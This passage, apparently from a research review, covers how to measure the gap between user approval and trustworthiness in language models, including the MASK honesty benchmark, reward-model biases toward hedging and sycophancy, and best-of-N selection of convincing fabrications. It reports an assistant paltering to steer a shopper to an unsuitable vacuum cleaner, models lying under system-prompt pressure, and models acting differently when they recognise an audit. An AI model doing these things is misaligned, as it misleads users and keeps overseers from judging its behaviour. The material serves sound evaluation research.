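Paltering was the most harmful after training. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the listed models had one, and the cheaper of them was $302. A third model was $268, but the list didn't give its filter type. Before training, the assistant named the two suitable models. After training, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised its bagless design, and didn't say which models had the filter.

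The size of the effect is less certain. An assistant can palter only if it has something to leave out, so paltering may be most common when the cheapest product is unsuitable and the customer is already at risk of a bad purchase. The regression includes only the four kinds of language, so it can't separate the harm done by paltering from the harm done by the situation.

The increases were also much smaller outside the shop where the models had trained, ranging from 7.9 to 9.9 points on BullshitEval and from 4.1 to 9.8 on political questions. Other pressures had comparable effects. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, its unverified claims rose by 26.1 points without further training.

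People rarely agreed on which answers contained these kinds of language. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is based on 1,200 participants, with ten judging each of 30 answers per category. O3-mini matched the majority in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least eight of the ten agreed. But matching the majority is a weak test when people mostly disagree. In a second study, participants agreed with o3-mini's verdict in 89 to 96% of individual judgements, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably swayed them.

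Weasel words are the least convincing category, because the instructions to o3-mini list "might" and "could" as warning signs, and an honest assistant needs these words when it is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. A developer who penalised every "might" could end up with a model that makes more unverified claims.

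### Honesty under pressure

Other tests compare a model's answers in two situations instead of correlating many claims with probabilities. The best known is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its 1,500 cases give a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. In some, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something different, much as in the shop example.

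The test works in three steps:

1. The model responds to the prompt that puts it under pressure.
2. The researchers ask it a neutral question about the same fact three times, for example whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions.
3. A language model works out which position each answer takes, and a program compares them.

If the answers to the neutral questions agree, they count as the model's belief. If the model then contradicts that belief under pressure, it is lying. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief and so can't lie about it. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth, so a model can do well on honesty and badly on accuracy, or the reverse.

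The automated verdicts matched the researchers' own in 86.4% of 150 cases. When the team later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the test 83.6% of the time.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This suggests that giving a model more knowledge won't by itself make it honest. It doesn't show that more computing power causes lying, because the models differed in many other ways.

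Telling the models to be honest helped a little, raising the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. Training the models to shift their internal representations towards those produced by honesty prompts added 6.6 and 13.1 points.

Honesty scores have risen since. In October 2026, the top scores on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses 500 private cases, were about 96%, compared with 60% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

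Newer models aren't always more honest, though. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert something it knew was false. Scores from different companies may not be comparable either, since SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a variant called MASK-Rectified.

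The honesty score is the share of cases in which a model doesn't lie, so it counts evasive answers and cases with no clear belief, which Scale Labs puts at about 25 to 35% of responses. A model can therefore score high without usually stating its belief. Suppose one model lies in 20% of cases, is honest in 40% and evades the rest, while another lies in 25% and is honest in 70%. The first scores higher, 80% against 75%, but when the models take a clear position, it lies 33% of the time and the second lies 26%.

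MASK also counts only explicit falsehoods. The assistant that recommended the $268 vacuum cleaner without mentioning its filter would pass, even though paltering did the most harm in the shop. The test doesn't cover guessing either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) argues that a model can be right most of the time and still be dishonest about the limits of its knowledge. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, a change MASK wouldn't detect.

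Researchers have tried other ways to establish what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) collects five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and keeps only the questions it consistently answers correctly. This rules out ignorance but also excludes every topic on which the model is mistaken or unsure. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks the model how likely its answer is to be true and, separately, how firmly it could defend it. A model that reports more confidence in its defence than in the answer may be arguing for something it doubts, but the paper warns that such reports don't establish what the model believes.

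All of these methods work only if the model answers candidly when the prompt gives it no reason to lie. If training on ratings taught a model to give a popular but false answer everywhere, it would give the same answer to the neutral question, and a test like MASK would count that as an honest mistake. Comparing the model's neutral answers before and after training, on questions with known answers, could reveal the change. Ren and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether training on ratings made any of them less honest.

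## Combining the measures in one test

To find out whether a training step made user ratings diverge from trustworthiness, researchers need to collect people's ratings of a model's answers and independently check those same answers, both before and after the step. Most of the studies above took only some of these measurements. Li and colleagues compared models before and after training but collected no ratings. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they asked evaluators whether answers were correct, not how helpful they were.

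Researchers haven't settled on a single score for divergence. The false positive rate, the calibration gap and the difference between satisfaction and utility measure different things, so they can't replace one another. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also propose separate measures in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of stock phrases and sycophancy in models from eight developers. They describe their framework as a protocol "rather than a validated composite index".

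### Testing one model before and after training

Both versions of the model should get the same prompts, system prompt and settings. Anyone testing a model over the internet should also record the exact version and date, because a developer can change the model without changing its name. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it under the same name three days later.

One answer per prompt isn't enough. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) describes a prompt from his work on a November 2026 pilot. With the temperature set to zero, which is supposed to make a model's answers nearly repeatable, the prompt produced the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs on one day and the opposite verdicts in all three runs six days later. For the pilot itself, he therefore drew five answers per prompt at the ordinary temperature.

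The prompts should resemble what users ask, but each needs a known answer. One way to get both is to collect real questions and have experts determine the answers before anyone rates the models' responses. Some prompts should include a user's mistaken belief or distress, since standard benchmarks can miss the errors these cause. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

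Raters should come from the people who use the model and shouldn't know which version wrote an answer. Each rater should see only one version's answer to any question, so that seeing one answer can't influence their judgement of the other. They should separately rate how helpful the answer is, say whether they think it is correct, and estimate the probability that it is. The experts who check correctness should see neither the ratings nor the version. Advice with no correct answer has to be checked against a later outcome.

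This design shows what changed during training but not which part of the training caused the change. A third version, trained for as long on the same prompts but without the ratings, would help separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of further training.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a model on 400 questions before and after preference training, with one rater per answer.

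| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approved | 240 (60%) | 280 (70%) | +10 points |
| Answers that were correct | 220 (55%) | 224 (56%) | +1 point |
| Approval-correctness gap | 5 points | 14 points | +9 points |
| Wrong answers approved, on the 160 questions both versions got wrong | 64 (40%) | 88 (55%) | +15 points |

The last row is the false positive rate. The developer has to look at each of the 160 questions to see how much of the rise could be due to chance.

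| | Approved after | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before | 48 | 16 |
| Rejected before | 40 | 56 |

On 104 questions the verdict stayed the same. The change comes entirely from the other 56, where raters approved 40 wrong answers only after training and 16 only before. With b = 40, c = 16 and n = 160,

change = (b − c) / n = 24 / 160 = 0.15

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(56 − 3.6) / 160 ≈ 0.045

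95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or about 0.06 to 0.24

The false positive rate therefore rose by 15 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 24. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a wider interval, 4 to 26, because it ignores that people are fooled on some of the same questions both times. To narrow the interval to 5 points on either side, the developer would need about 1,260 questions instead of 400.

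The same method works for correctness. After training, 20 wrong answers became correct and 16 correct answers became wrong. That is a net gain of 1 point, with an interval of about −2 to +4. The developer can't tell whether accuracy changed, but can be fairly confident that raters now approve more of the model's mistakes.

The growth in the approval-correctness gap is harder to interpret. Six of the 9 points come from the 160 questions that both versions got wrong. The other 3 come from the remaining 240 questions, where raters may have begun to approve correct answers that they used to reject. That would be an improvement, but it would widen the gap as much as approving wrong answers does.

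These intervals assume that the questions are independent. They are too narrow if one rater judges 40 answers or ten questions share a passage. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which draws whole raters or passages at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result thousands of times. The middle 95% of those results forms the new interval.

### What a composite score hides

Suppose the developer averages approval, correctness and the share of wrong answers that raters rejected. In the example, these go from 60, 55 and 60 to 70, 56 and 45. The average falls only from 58.3 to 57.0, although approval rose by 10 points and the share of wrong answers rejected fell by 15. If the developer counts approval twice, the average rises from 58.75 to 60.25. Whether the model appears to have improved depends on the weights, and no set of weights is obviously correct.

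Real models also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that hallucination and sycophancy had improved markedly since Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Such opposing changes could cancel out in a score for overall tone. In Mohammadi's pilot, telling a small Llama model to answer only from its reference material cut unsupported claims from 90% to 6% of the parts the material didn't cover, but raised the share of answers the model withheld when the material did contain them from 1% to 7%.

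Even a measure of one behaviour can combine opposite changes. When a user challenges an answer, a model may switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Wu and colleagues recommend counting the two separately, because frequent switching could mean either that the model gives in to pressure or that it accepts good corrections.

A developer can decide whether to release a model without combining the measures into one score. It can set a minimum for each measure, so that popularity can't make up for a rise in convincing mistakes. For example, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block a release over hallucination or deception even if A/B tests look good.

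### Comparing rankings of models

With several models, researchers can rank them once by user preference and once by trustworthiness, then calculate how well the rankings agree. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

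Suppose voters rank five models A, B, C, D, E and a truthfulness test ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Despite this high correlation, the two rankings put different models first, and a developer choosing a model wants to know which is best. Two unrelated rankings of five models would also reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. A correlation from ten models is also imprecise. The correlation of 0.73 between benchmark progress and human ratings in *RSI Arena* has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.9, even if one treats its ten models as a random sample. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the number of independent cases is usually smaller than the number of models.

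Shared ability can also create a correlation. Stronger models tend to write answers that people like and to know more facts, so the two rankings may agree for that reason alone. A partial correlation estimates what remains when ability is held constant:

(r_PT − r_PA · r_TA) / √((1 − r_PA²)(1 − r_TA²))

Here P is preference, T is trustworthiness, A is ability, and each r is the correlation between two of them. If preference and trustworthiness correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with ability at 0.8, then holding ability constant changes the correlation between preference and trustworthiness from 0.6 to −0.04 / 0.36 ≈ −0.11. But this correction depends on a good measure of ability. If that measure includes factual questions, holding it constant removes some of the truthfulness that the researchers wanted to study.

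Answer length is harder to adjust for. Voters favour longer answers, which have room for more correct facts and more errors, so length can raise or lower the correlation depending on how the trustworthiness test scores those facts and errors. Researchers can add length to the Bradley-Terry formula, as the citation studies did. But if training raises ratings by making answers longer, and users trust longer answers more than they should, then length is part of the divergence and adjusting for it would hide the problem. It makes sense to report the correlation with and without the adjustment.

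Comparing changes during training avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can plot each model's change in preference against its change in trustworthiness, which removes the effect of its starting ability. A correlation between rankings can't detect a problem that affects all models equally, because if every model's false positive rate rose by 15 points, their order would stay the same.

### Checking automated judges

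Human raters and experts are expensive, so developers often have a language model judge the answers. The judge's errors then affect the result. Mohammadi gave two models three-part questions and reference material that covered only some of the parts. A model handled a part properly if it answered from the material, or made no claim when the material didn't cover that part. Two different models then judged the same 300 answers. The table shows the share of parts that each judge considered properly handled.

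| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | +0.10 (+0.01 to +0.19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 (−0.11 to +0.08) |

Haiku came out as the better model when Haiku was the judge, but there was no detectable difference between the two models when Sonnet was the judge. Haiku was more lenient than Sonnet towards both models, which probably explains most of the gap between the judges. That gap was larger on Haiku's own answers. Haiku may have favoured them, but the two models also write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations. Haiku's original lead was also only just distinguishable from zero. The pilot used 30 cases, all written by one person, and two judges from the same company, so its result is a reason for caution about relying on one judge, but not an estimate of how often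 the choice of judge matters.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels is the obvious check, but simple agreement can flatter the judge. If a judge and a person each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In that situation, 90% agreement gives a κ of only 0.44. Mohammadi cites Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges, which found the same inflation and found that the judges' ranking changed between benchmarks.

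In his own checks, agreement with the judge depended heavily on the categories. In the first round, he and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (κ = 0.89). He then added a category for answers that were right but included an unsupported claim, and agreement fell to 18 of 30 (κ = 0.45). A typical case was an answer that turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". Five of the twelve disagreements in that round were his own mistakes, so human labels need checking too. After he clarified the rules, κ in a third round was 0.52 for Haiku and 0.61 for Sonnet.

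RAGAS faithfulness, a widely used metric, can also fail. It measures the share of an answer's statements that the supplied material supports. It gave less than full marks to all 20 answers tested, including the five that Mohammadi considered faultless. One reason is that it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so an answer loses marks for stating that information is missing.

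A test of divergence also requires checking the judge on answers from both versions of the model, because training may make mistakes harder for the judge to notice, as it did for the human evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In the invented example, suppose the judge accepts every right answer but misses 10% of the wrong ones before training and 25% after. Measured correctness would rise from 59.5% to 67%, when the real increase was 1 point. Checking the judge only on answers from before training wouldn't reveal that it misses more mistakes afterward.

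### What developers publish

The most specific recent figures on sycophancy come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, which defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. In about 4,000 automated investigations per model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Wu and colleagues point out that these averages don't show what percentage of everyday conversations are sycophantic.

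A model may also behave differently in an audit if it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises the card for giving little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

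Anthropic's cards cover several separate honesty failures. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview includes tests for invented facts, invented inputs, acceptance of false premises and giving in to pressure. It also includes calibration as part of honesty, meaning that the model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. This is the model's own calibration, and measuring the calibration gap also requires asking users how confident they are. The November card keeps an automated audit and a section on honesty, as Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a guide to the card.

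OpenAI puts more emphasis on deception during tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception in coding and with a broken search tool. None of the card's headings on safety, health, hallucinations, alignment or monitoring mentions sycophancy or calibration, whereas the GPT-5 card listed reduced sycophancy among that model's main advances. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include a test called Blocker Deception.

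One chart in the Astra card plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra does better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Such a chart can reveal a model that became safer by refusing more, but it doesn't measure whether users overrate the model's answers. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different cards because its graders and datasets change, so successive cards don't provide a reliable before-and-after comparison.

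Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash were Google's main general models when Wu and colleagues finished their review on 1 October 2026. In the model cards for both, Google assesses the tone of refusals, which is much narrower than sycophancy. A model can refuse some requests politely and still endorse a user's false belief when it answers others.

These documents mostly report users' opinions in other forms. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly. This is an impression of the models' writing, and showing whether the clearer answers were also more reliable would require measuring accuracy on the same answers. OpenAI tests for hallucinations on cases that users flagged, which ties the test to real complaints. However, users flag the problems they notice, so flagged cases will tend to leave out the convincing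 mistakes that a false positive rate is meant to count.

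## Whether stronger reward models carry less bias

Building a better reward model does not necessarily stop it from favouring pleasing answers over reliable ones. It can get better at predicting which answer people prefer without getting better at scoring true answers above false ones. Where people misjudge answers, a model that predicts their preferences more accurately will also reproduce their mistakes.

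Suppose 60% of raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one. A reward model predicts the most votes by always ranking the wrong answer first, which matches 60% of them, while a model that ranks the right answer first matches only 40%. A developer who keeps the model that better predicts raters' choices would therefore discard the more truthful one.

### Copying raters and exaggerating them

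Reward models can also favor a feature more strongly than the raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how four reward models trained on the same public set of comparisons responded to length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair.

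On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models tended to choose answers that had them (+0.36). The disagreement was largest for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Yet in a sample of the training data, raters had preferred jargon only slightly, choosing the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

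The reward models, however, chose the more sycophantic version about as often as people did, so they were copying a human preference. Predicting people's choices more accurately wouldn't remove that preference. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, so most of it remained.

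### What RewardBench 2 tests

RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *RewardBench 2* (2025), mostly checks reward models against correct answers instead of people's votes. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is acceptable, so random guessing gets 25%. The final score is the average over six areas:

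- Factuality (475 prompts): spotting false statements, including subtle errors that the researchers told a language model to insert.
- Precise instructions (160): checking constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Mathematics (183): picking the correct solution.
- Safety (450): judging when a model should comply and when it should refuse.
- Focus (495): telling an answer to the question from one that drifts off topic.
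- Ties (102): scoring several equally good answers about the same, such as different colours of the rainbow, and all of them above wrong ones.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led in 2025, with 84.1% overall and 84.6% on factuality. So on about 15% of the factual prompts, it gave its highest score to an inaccurate answer. Two language models had to agree on each factuality label, and people only spot-checked the labels, so some of those apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

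A reward model's overall score doesn't show why it picks a wrong answer. The model may be unable to identify the correct answer, or it may be able to but still score the wrong one higher because of its tone. Telling these cases apart requires changing the tone while keeping the facts the same.

### Biases in high-scoring reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three come from Skywork, including the RewardBench 2 leader, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which helped create that benchmark. The fifth dates from 2023 and is based on an older architecture called DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models tested, Skywork-Qwen-8B, is also used in the final training stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for turning an open model into a chatbot.

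The table gives percentages, except for the loss from hedging, which is in percentage points. The benchmark scores are from Fein and colleagues' own runs. For three of the models, these scores were 5 to 7 points higher than those Malik and colleagues published.

| | RewardBench 2 | Concise right answer beats wrong one | Padded right answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge | Follows the user's wrong suggestion |
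|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |

To test for length bias, the team paired a wrong solution to each school mathematics problem with a right one of about the same length (171 words on average). A language model then padded the right solution to about 477 words without changing its answer. Since both versions are right, an unbiased reward model should score each above the wrong solution equally often.

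DeBERTa did no better than chance on the concise solutions but picked the padded ones 83.7% of the time. It was rewarding length, which someone who saw only the second figure would have mistaken for skill at mathematics.

The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, but they overcorrected, and the models favored short ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the right solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was padded. The score still depends on something other than correctness, so a language model trained on it could learn that a short wrong solution scores higher than a long correct one. But some of the drop may be deserved, because the padding could have introduced mistakes or made a solution harder to follow.

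A reward model can also penalise padding in one setting and favour length in another. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores still rose with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2 (correlation 0.30). *Rufus-Air* adds a length penalty to this model's scores. That could be sensible for general conversation but harmful for worked solutions.

Fein and colleagues added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers to questions from four benchmarks. A reward model that can identify the right answer should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. But when the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

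When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, the benchmark leader's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46%, so it chose the wrong answer more often than not. DeBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, but it was already close to chance, so the small drop doesn't show that DeBERTa is unbiased. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the plain version of a wrong answer also usually scored higher than the hedged version. Optimising a language model against such scores would encourage confident wording whether or not the answer is correct.

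To test for bias toward agreement, the researchers included a suggested answer in the user's message. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so ignorance can't explain the errors. When the suggested answer was wrong, the reward models still favored it in 23.7 to 63.3% of cases.

The newer models did better than DeBERTa, but they ranked differently on this test than on RewardBench 2. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 10 points higher than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on that benchmark, but it followed the wrong suggestion 58.3% of the time, compared with 43.1% for Skywork.

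All five models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions. When the options were listed within a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On another benchmark, BigBench, the difference was zero.

**Writing style.** The team measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a particular language model's writing. For language model m, the measure is

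Δs = s_m − median of s over the other language models

where s is the average log-probability per byte that a language model gives to the answer. An answer with a high Δs looks more natural to model m than to the rest. The size of the correlation between Δs and reward averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model favoured text typical of one particular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Part of this could be deserved if answers in that style also tend to be better, which the measure doesn't control for.

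### Projecting a bias out

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the reward from them. If a bias corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, it should be possible to remove the bias by deleting that direction.

To find it, the researchers average the activations h for answers with the feature, such as a hedge, and subtract the average for matching answers without it. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction p. The repaired activations are

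h′ = h − α(p · h)p

where p · h is how far h extends along p, and α is the strength of the repair. At α = 1, nothing remains along p.

As a toy example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers, the reward is their sum, and hedging lowers the first number. A hedged correct answer with activations (−2, 3) gets a reward of 1, while an unhedged wrong answer with activations (1, 1) gets 2. Deleting the first number changes the rewards to 3 and 1, so the correct answer scores higher.

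The next table shows results before and after the repair. The two agreement columns show results on BigBench, where the repair lowered wrong agreement in all five models. "Helpful agreement" is how often a user's correct suggestion leads the reward model to get a question right that it would otherwise get wrong.

| | Padded right answer beats wrong one (%) | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Wrong agreement (%) | Helpful agreement (%) |
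|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 30.5 → 17.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 54.5 → 30.2 | 65.9 → 26.2 |
| DeBERTa | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 68.7 → 64.6 | 41.2 → 34.2 |

The repair worked best on hedging, where it removed nearly all of the loss and left the reward models able to distinguish appropriate hedges from inappropriate ones. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the plain version of an answer above the hedged one on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Afterwards, it scored the plain version higher 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 34% of the time on those it ranked incorrectly.

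The results for answer order were mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. Each of these repairs lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point, and combining them lowered it by 0.8 points.

Full strength (α = 1) isn't always best. In a related test, each answer came with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and accuracy. At full strength, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences had contained useful information. A developer would need answers of known correctness to choose the strength.

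The length repair also looks less useful for newer models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 ordinary solutions to new mathematics problems, the repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and none of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. Before the repair, those four models' scores barely depended on length among solutions to the same problem, so the padded pairs had exposed a weakness that ordinary sampling rarely triggers.

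Deleting a direction from the activations worked poorly against sycophancy. On BigBench, it reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions, but it usually reduced agreement with right ones more. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. A linear classifier on the activations had trouble distinguishing agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.77. The activations seem to represent agreement in general, so deleting that direction also reduces agreement with right suggestions.

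Fein and colleagues also class writing style as resistant, arguing that it is entangled with content and varies between prompts. Their evidence for this is weaker, since a linear classifier could barely detect style in four of the five models after they deleted a single direction. Even a successful repair might shift the pressure to another trait, which is called bias substitution.

### From an accurate reward to a good model

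Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-N sampling. In their experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from the same language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these tests, and factuality was the most predictive of the benchmark's six areas.

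The results were different for PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train the same language model with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest scorers did much worse, because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained, or because their training prompts differed from those used for PPO. The researchers advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model.

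Other studies found a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model optimised against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared ten reward models, using each in turn as the standard of truth for the others. Accuracy correlated with the optimised model's quality at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but equally accurate reward models could give quite different results. These figures may overstate the connection, because the reward models differed only in how many of their training labels the researchers had flipped at random, whereas real reward models also differ in what they get wrong.

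*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 existing reward models to train four small language models. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation among top models on the first version of RewardBench.

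One reason is that accuracy mostly reflects typical answers, while optimisation selects the highest-scoring ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible answers to a question, 500 are right and worth 0.8, and 499 are wrong and worth 0. The reward model gives each of these a score equal to its worth. The remaining answer is a convincing fabrication, which is worth 0 but which the reward model scores at 1. The reward model's average squared error is only 0.001, and it ranks 99.8% of pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. But best-of-N picks the fabrication whenever it is among the N draws.

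| N | Chance of picking the fabrication | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.29 |

With 1,000 draws, selection by a nearly perfect reward model gives worse answers than no selection at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen in general. If ε² is the average squared error, the loss from overrated answers can grow roughly as

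√(N · ε²)

A more accurate reward model therefore delays the damage. Reducing its squared error by a factor of 100 allows about 100 times as many draws before the loss reaches the same size.

Their alternative to best-of-N multiplies each answer's starting probability by max(0, r − λ) / c, where r is the predicted reward, c sets how cautious the method is, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This limits how much more likely any answer can become. In the example, with c = 0.1, the fabrication appears 0.4% of the time no matter how many answers the method draws, and the average true value is 0.80.

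Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable to such rare answers, at least at first. Shang and colleagues show that an answer's influence on training depends on how often the model already gives it, so overrating an answer the model almost never writes does little harm. This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. It also does not cover biases involving hedging or agreement, because confident and agreeable answers are common from the start.

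Some errors even help training. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, training can get stuck on it, and a reward model that underrates the mediocre answer avoids this. Conversely, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a model slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when the answers a model is likely to give all get nearly the same reward. Their lower limit on training time scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is ten times as long.

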